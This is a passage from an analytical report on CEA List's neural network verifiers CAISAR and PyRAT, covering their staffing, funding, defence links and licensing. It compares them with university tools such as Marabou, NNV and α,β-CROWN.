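CAISAR's team has been fairly stable. All five people who wrote the 2022 paper were still publishing on CEA's two tools in 2025, four of them on CAISAR and Lemesle on PyRAT. Aymeric Varasse, one of the six who wrote the 2025 CAISAR paper, now lists an address at Software Heritage, an archive of public source code.

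But CEA also fills gaps with short contracts:

- In *New release of CAISAR, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness*, the announcement of version 0.2 in June 2023, the developers said they were looking for interns, doctoral students and people for fixed-term posts.
- The 2025 internship mentioned above lasts three to six months. The intern is to add class hierarchies to CAISAR and use PyRAT to prove, for example, that a network may mistake a dog for a cat but never for a car.
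- CEA's *Confidence-based safety properties in CAISAR* advertises an internship of five to six months on properties that take the network's confidence into account. Alberti and colleagues list the same subject among their plans for the platform.
- Frama-C's *Latest News* carries an advertisement for a two-year computer scientist post at CEA List, so even the older platform recruits this way.

The advertisements suggest that interns and doctoral students often start new features, while a few permanent staff maintain the programs. Relying on temporary staff is normal in research organisations and a good way to try out ideas, but it does little to ensure that a feature will still work in ten years. PyRAT seems to have about three permanent staff, no more than many university groups.

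### Where the money comes from

The published funding comes from the European Union and from the French state, through its France 2030 investment plan. The two teams name their funders in their papers but not the amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work the grants cover and how much CEA pays for from its own budget.

| Source | Tool | What is public about its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| France 2030, through IRT SystemX | PyRAT | probably the work in Confiance.ai, on large image networks |
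| DeepGreen (France 2030) | PyRAT and CAISAR | neural networks on embedded hardware |
| SAIF (France 2030) | CAISAR | support for the platform, with no further detail |
| TRUMPET (European Union) | PyRAT | local robustness of privacy-protecting networks for medicine |
| SPARTA (European Union) | PyRAT | a pilot for a European network of cybersecurity centres; PyRAT's part is not described |
| AINCEPTION (European Defence Fund) | PyRAT | AI for cyber defence operations; PyRAT's part is not described |

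Companies add to this through joint projects. Technip Energies worked with CEA List on the mooring-line network, and Airbus worked with it on the 8-bit collision-avoidance networks, but neither company has said publicly what it paid.

The national programme Confiance.ai mattered most in the early years. It brought companies with industrial problems together with institutes that had methods to try. CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software* describes CAISAR as a product of the programme and mentions a trial on weld inspection at Renault.

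The next programme for CEA's tools was DeepGreen, the CEA-led project behind the Aidge platform. The change of programme has influenced the software. CAISAR gained support for quantised networks in June 2025, and Lemesle and colleagues now plan to work with Aidge on networks that mix integers and floating-point numbers. This work suits aviation, so it serves both the funder and the certifier.

Funding to develop a tool does not always cover maintaining it. Grants pay for new work, but CEA's work for Airbus between 2012 and 2017 was largely bug fixes, regression tests and an importer for old specifications. Airbus's contract paid for this continuing support. Neither the PyRAT paper nor the CAISAR paper mentions a similar contract. For now, CAISAR's "durable support" is a promise by its developers, although four years of steady releases make it credible.

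### How little is public about defence

Defence is one of CEA's official missions, but little can be inferred from this about its verifiers. CEA's military side, best known for designing France's nuclear warheads, is a separate division. CEA List belongs to the technological research division, as TrustInSoft's *Frama-C technology meets NIST high assurance standards* notes.

The only explicit link between PyRAT and defence is the AINCEPTION grant. AINCEPTION is a European Defence Fund project on AI for cyber defence operations. The fund pays for joint defence research by companies and institutes from several EU countries. Some work on PyRAT must have served the project, but Lemesle and colleagues don't say what it was. The applications they describe are offshore platforms, industrial image classifiers, medical networks and ACAS Xu.

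Alberti and colleagues say that companies have used CAISAR on cases that are not public. Some of those cases could be military, but commercial secrecy is an equally good explanation for keeping them private.

The link to military use is slightly clearer for CEA's tools for ordinary software. Airbus used Caveat on the A400M, a military transport aircraft. Dassault Aviation, which builds the Rafale fighter and business jets, uses Frama-C for technology research, according to CEA-List. Both cases involve C code. No published source connects a CEA proof about a neural network to a weapon or a military aircraft in service, and the AINCEPTION grant is not evidence of such a connection.

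### University tools that lasted, and some that may not have

Alberti and colleagues chose SAVer as their example, and it supports their case, though they were comparing it with their own platform. SAVer was far faster than PyRAT on the same images, so losing a small specialised tool is a real disadvantage for anyone who only wants robustness proofs.

It is less clear whether ETH Zurich still maintains its verifiers. Its researchers produced DeepZ and DeepPoly, which they packaged in a verifier called ERAN, and later MN-BaB. Neither ERAN nor MN-BaB appears in the VNN-COMP rankings from 2023 to 2025, but this is weak evidence of neglect, since a lab can maintain a program without entering it in a competition. The ideas have survived in PyRAT, which uses DeepZ's treatment of the ReLU and includes its own version of the DeepPoly domain. When a university stops maintaining a verifier, others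 can program the mathematics again from the papers, but the tested code is lost.

Other university tools contradict the claim that labs can't keep software going:

| Tool | Home | Early dated record | Recent dated record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frama-C | CEA List | first public release, 2008 | package of July 2026 |
| PyRAT | CEA List | start of development, 2019 | VNN-COMP entry, 2026 |
| CAISAR | CEA List | version 0.1, July 2022 | version 5.0, December 2025, then 6.0 |
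| Marabou | Stanford, Hebrew University | Reluplex, its predecessor, 2017 | paper on version 2.0, July 2024 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | version 1.0, 2020 | version 3.0, 2026 |
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and others | first VNN-COMP win, 2021 | fifth win in a row, 2025 |

Marabou is the closest parallel to Frama-C. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists seventeen authors, including Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and Kyle Julian, who all worked on Reluplex in 2017. Students came and went, but two of the original researchers, now professors, stayed with the project. Some of the seventeen presumably contributed only a little, but more people know Marabou's code than can know PyRAT's.

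NNV has a similar history. Its developers' version list begins in 2020, when the tool handled simple and convolutional networks. It added recurrent networks in 2023, and video data and graph neural networks in 2026. Years of development do not guarantee quality, however, as NNV produced false proofs on CIFAR-100 in 2025.

On the present evidence, institutes do not maintain neural network verifiers better than university labs do. The best verifier comes from universities and has led the field for longer than CAISAR has existed. A tool seems to last when a few senior people stay with it and someone outside the team wants it, and universities can meet both conditions.

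Universities reward new results, so α,β-CROWN's team has strong reason to improve its program each year but little reason to maintain the 2023 version for one aircraft maker. CEA has done this kind of maintenance for Airbus, and it has the staff and legal status to sign a contract for it. Whether it will do the same for PyRAT depends on whether a customer asks. No manufacturer has needed to ask so far, because none has certified an aircraft with a proof about a neural network.

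### Does it matter that PyRAT is closed source?

CEA's PyRAT is closed source. CEA can provide it free of charge for research and teaching under an academic licence, but other users have to arrange access with CEA. CEA's other tool, CAISAR, is open source under version 2 of the LGPL, which lets companies use it alongside their own closed products, provided they publish any changes they make to CAISAR itself when they distribute it.

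Frama-C has the same type of licence. In *The Dogged Pursuit of Bug-Free C Programs*, Baudin, Bobot and colleagues (2021) explain that they wanted outsiders to be able to write plug-ins, including commercial ones, while improvements to the core were shared with everybody. The company TrustInSoft sells an industrial version of Frama-C on this basis. Lemesle and colleagues don't explain why PyRAT has a different type of licence.

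Anyone can download OCaml's copy of CAISAR, build it, run its tests and connect a new verifier to it. Researchers at the Technical University of Dortmund and at an AI verification lab in Edinburgh use CAISAR. Only CEA can build PyRAT from source or change it.

Public source code is less important to a certifier than it may seem, though, because an aviation authority can examine confidential evidence and a closed tool can still qualify at the lowest level. A licensed PyRAT user can also retrieve the sets that the tool computed for individual layers, save the tree of splits, and see how many noise symbols and constraints the analysis held at any point. Since the formulas for zonotopes are public, an engineer could recompute a few layers independently and check that PyRAT's sets are large enough.

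Lemesle and colleagues report that PyRAT was one of only two verifiers that the developers of SoundnessBench judged correct, although it gave no verdict on that benchmark in the 2025 competition. Frama-C has passed a stricter outside test, set by NIST, the American standards institute. CEA-List says Frama-C is one of the few tools in the world to meet NIST's criteria for sound analysis. No official body has published a comparable test for neural network verifiers.

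Open code does not prevent errors either. NeuralSAT's code is public, yet in 2025 it reported proofs of 12 false properties on SoundnessBench. The comparison of verifiers that exposed false counterexamples from Marabou's Python interface would also have exposed them in a closed tool. Openness helped afterwards, because Alberti and colleagues reported the fault on Marabou's public issue tracker, where other users can read about it and see what the developers did.

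The strongest objections to closed source are that users can't check the code for errors that tests miss, and can't maintain the tool if its developers abandon it. For example, PyRAT's published formula for integer conversion is inconsistent. Tests might miss such a mistake in the program if it affected only a few values, but someone reading the code could check for it in minutes. If CEA dropped PyRAT, a manufacturer with a certified network could not legally or practically take over the program unless its contract gave it access to the source, whereas it could take over the open-source CAISAR.

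CAISAR also makes it easier to replace an obsolete verifier. When Caveat became obsolete, CEA had to write a translator so that Airbus could reuse its old specifications in Frama-C. A requirement written in CAISAR's language isn't tied to one verifier, so an engineer can check it with PyRAT today and with α,β-CROWN or a future tool. This works only if the new verifier can also prove the property, and the ACAS Xu experiment showed that verifiers' abilities are still uneven.
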